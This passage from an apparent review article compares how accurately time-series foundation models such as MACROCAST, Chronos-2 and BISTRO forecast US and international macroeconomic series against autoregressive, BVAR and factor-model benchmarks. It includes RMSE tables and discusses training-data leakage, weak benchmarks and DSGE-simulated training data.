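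MACROCAST's accuracy relative to Chronos-2 depends on the choice of series. Across all 123 series, MACROCAST was more accurate at four horizons, tied at six months and less accurate for the current month. On a set of 18 headline indicators, Chronos-2 was more accurate at every horizon except one month ahead. Chronos-2 was also far more accurate for housing, with a median ratio of 0.76 at twelve months against MACROCAST's 0.92. Broader training data might explain this, but so might leakage, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

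| Series | Horizon in months | BVAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Employment | 3 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Employment | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 3 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
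| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Unemployment rate | 12 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Federal funds rate | 3 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Federal funds rate | 12 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

MACROCAST's best result is for employment, but an AR(1) is a weak benchmark there. Monthly employment growth is roughly a slow trend plus noise, so a good forecast averages several recent months, while an AR(1) uses only the latest one. The test does not include an autoregression with more lags. But MACROCAST's one-month RMSE was also 13% lower than the BVAR's, so the weak benchmark explains only part of the gain.

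The BVAR was also a poor benchmark, at least for interest rates. Its one-month RMSE for the federal funds rate was 56% higher than the AR(1)'s. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the transformations that make the series stationary. Their BVAR also uses priors that favour random walks, which may not suit data that are already differenced.

MACROCAST gained most around the 2001 recession and the 2008–09 crisis. In the calm years of the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019, the AR(1) was hard to beat. From 2022 to 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steadily, MACROCAST forecast the federal funds rate much less accurately than the AR(1) did.

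These results don't show whether such a model would forecast quarterly GDP better. Industrial production is the monthly series most similar to GDP, and MACROCAST's RMSE for it was 3% below the AR(1)'s at three months and no lower at twelve. Quarterly series also have a third as many observations for fine-tuning, and FRED-QD's archive of vintages is too short for a similar test that covers the financial crisis.

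### Foundation models against BVARs and factor models

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar reached a less favourable conclusion in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, which used monthly FRED-MD data up to 2023. Only two of the five foundation models, MOIRAI and Google's TimesFM, could compete with a simple autoregression. Those two were about as accurate as BVARs and factor models, or slightly less accurate, and occasionally produced unreasonable forecasts. They did relatively better after the pandemic, but their training data included those years. Such leakage should have helped the foundation models, so their failure to beat the econometric models is more convincing than better performance would have been.

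In a September 2025 revision, the three economists added a hybrid in which a BVAR forecasts first and a foundation model forecasts the BVAR's errors. The hybrid consistently did better than either kind of model alone. It uses the same idea as nesting a VAR in a recurrent network, except that the nonlinear part is pretrained.

In a May 2026 working paper, Pablo Guerron-Quintana and two colleagues compared Chronos-2 with BVARs of three sizes, again on FRED-MD. According to *MACROCAST*, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, especially in crises. Contamination would also help most in past crises, because a model's training data may show how they ended. *Chronos-2* (2025), the model's first technical report, discloses that Guerron-Quintana works at Amazon and helped develop the model. In MACROCAST's real-time test, Chronos-2 was also more accurate than a BVAR for the median series, which supports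 the finding but does not remove the leakage.

These results may differ from the 2024 results because foundation models have improved. Chronos-2 can also read several related series together, which many earlier models could not. In a test on components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model was about as accurate as automated ARIMA and similar methods when it forecast each series alone, and significantly more accurate when it also used the related series. The statistical methods forecast each series separately, so part of the gain comes from having more information.

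### BISTRO and quarterly GDP

The BIS's model, BISTRO, has been tested on quarterly GDP. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026, *Introducing BISTRO*) built it by fine-tuning MOIRAI on 4,925 macroeconomic series from 63 economies. They convert every series to daily data by repeating the last published figure until a new one comes out, so one model can handle monthly and quarterly series together.

The table gives RMSEs relative to an AR(1) for year-on-year GDP growth, with horizons in quarters. The test years are 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onwards.

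| Model | Economy | h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISTRO | Average of all | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| MOIRAI | Average of all | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 2.12 |
| BISTRO | United States | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| MOIRAI | United States | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.26 |

BISTRO's errors were on average about a fifth to a quarter lower than the AR(1)'s up to three quarters ahead, but for the United States they were 31% to 39% higher. BISTRO did much better on US unemployment, where its RMSE was 38% to 50% lower than the AR(1)'s from one month to a year ahead.

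Part of the average gain for GDP may come from the way year-on-year growth is calculated. Suppose GDP grows by 0.5% every quarter except for one fall of 2%. Year-on-year growth drops from about 2% to −0.5%, stays there for four quarters and then returns to 2%. A model with a longer history can be used to predict when growth will return to 2%, because that history includes the date of the fall. An AR(1) uses only the latest value, −0.5%, so it makes the same forecast in all four quarters. An autoregression with five lags would have been a fairer benchmark.

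The test is also very short. A single year has only four quarterly outcomes, and the ratios for individual countries at four quarters ahead range from 0.13 to 8.15. The US result, which counts against BISTRO, and the average, which favors it, are therefore both weak evidence. The test does not fully prevent leakage either. Koyuncu and colleagues describe a training set that runs from 1984 to 2024 with only the test years removed, so a forecast for 1995 could draw on patterns from the following decades.

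The BIS's summary article, *BISTRO* (2026), highlights the US inflation surge of 2021. From June 2021 on, BISTRO forecast that inflation would persist, while the AR(1) and MOIRAI forecast a quick decline. But the surge was in BISTRO's training data. Koyuncu and colleagues reply that the model was trained on unlabelled month-on-month figures and would have reproduced the surge exactly if it had memorised them, which it did not. This is evidence against exact recall, but BISTRO could still have learned from dozens of economies in 2021 and 2022 that inflation of this kind lasted.

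General pretraining and economic data each contributed to BISTRO's accuracy. Without fine-tuning, MOIRAI forecast GDP worse than an AR(1), and a version trained from scratch on BIS data alone was less accurate than BISTRO. Guerron-Quintana's team found that fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample made most of its forecasts worse, which they attributed to overfitting. The results are compatible, because BISTRO had thousands of series for fine-tuning and MACROCAST had thousands of simulated panels.

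The most favourable claim for quarterly GDP comes from New Zealand. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) applied Chronos, TimeGPT and MOIRAI to GDP growth from 1999 to 2024 without fine-tuning or any other inputs. They conclude that the models can match or beat the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's factor model and boosted trees, and that they lose accuracy in sudden shocks but recover faster than classical models. That would improve on Graham's LSTM, which was trained only on New Zealand data and was less accurate than a VAR at every horizon. But the errors are hard to compare with the Reserve Bank's, because the Bank forecast quarterly growth in real time, whereas the foundation models used the published series of annual growth rates. The study also includes neither a VAR nor a DSGE model.

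### Training a network on a DSGE model's simulations

A DSGE model can generate any amount of artificial data. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, revised in August 2026, Siddhartha Chib, Fei Tan and Zhixun Zhang use such data to train transformers for seven US series. They took the Smets-Wouters model, added shocks with changing volatility and more frequent extremes, and estimated it on the 50 quarters up to 1959. They then simulated 10,000 histories of 1,000 quarters each, drawing new parameters for each history so that the simulations reflect uncertainty about the economy.

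Each transformer has about 52,000 parameters and uses the last four quarters of all seven series to forecast one of them a quarter ahead. Training combines the simulations with 231 real quarters, from 1960 to 2017:

loss = α × (loss on real data) + (1 − α) × (loss on simulated data)

In the main version α is 0.1, so the 231 real quarters together get 10% of the weight and the ten million simulated quarters get 90%. Each real quarter therefore counts almost 5,000 times as much as a simulated one. Chib and his co-authors mix real and simulated data from the start because they expect that fine-tuning on a few hundred real quarters would hardly change a network already trained on millions of simulated ones.

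The transformers forecast which tenth of the historical range the next value will fall in. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the correct tenth over the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025. These means were calculated from the published log scores. A model that gave every tenth the same probability would score 10%.

| Series | VAR(4) | Transformer, 90% simulated | Transformer, 10% simulated |
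|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 3.3% | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Consumption growth | 5.3% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Investment growth | 4.7% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Wage growth | 12.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Hours worked | 63% | 50% | 57% |
| Inflation | 2.5% | 13.4% | 10.9% |
| Interest rate | 20% | 42% | 30% |

The transformer trained mostly on simulated data beat the VAR on five of the seven series. For output growth, it was barely better than giving each tenth an equal probability. It picked the correct tenth in 4 of the 31 quarters, against 2 for the VAR and about 3 expected from guessing. The VAR's low scores probably come from a few pandemic quarters to which it gave almost no probability. A single quarter with a probability of one in ten billion would cut a 31-quarter geometric mean by more than half. The transformer did better on interest rates, with 22 correct against 15, but the test omits the random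 walk, a strong benchmark for interest rates.

More simulated data improved forecasts of every series except hours worked, so the DSGE model is useful as a source of shrinkage. It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from economic theory. With only 50 quarters to estimate 50 parameters, the simulations depend heavily on the priors, which Smets and Wouters chose when decades of later data were available.

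If macroeconomic data really came from a linear DSGE model with normal shocks and known parameters, the Kalman filter would already give the forecasts with the lowest expected squared error. A network trained on simulations from that model could at best match those forecasts, however many simulations it was trained on.

Simulations can be more useful when they come from several models or sets of parameters. Suppose half the simulated economies have a coefficient on past growth of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and a country's history is four times as likely with 0.8. A well-trained network should forecast as if the coefficient were 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An economist who weighted the two models by their probabilities would get the same answer, but the network can do this quickly for thousands of possible models. It needs a long history to tell them apart, and the four quarters that Chib's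 transformers use provide little evidence. Adding real data can correct errors that all the simulated economies share.

Two comparisons would show whether networks achieve this in practice. MACROCAST learns from simulated BVARs, factor models and autoregressions, so the natural benchmark is an average of those models' own forecasts, but the MACROCAST paper does not include that comparison. Chib and his co-authors reported neither the DSGE model's own forecasts nor those of a BVAR with a prior taken from a DSGE model. That method, which Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide published in 2004, combines the same two sources of information in a linear model.
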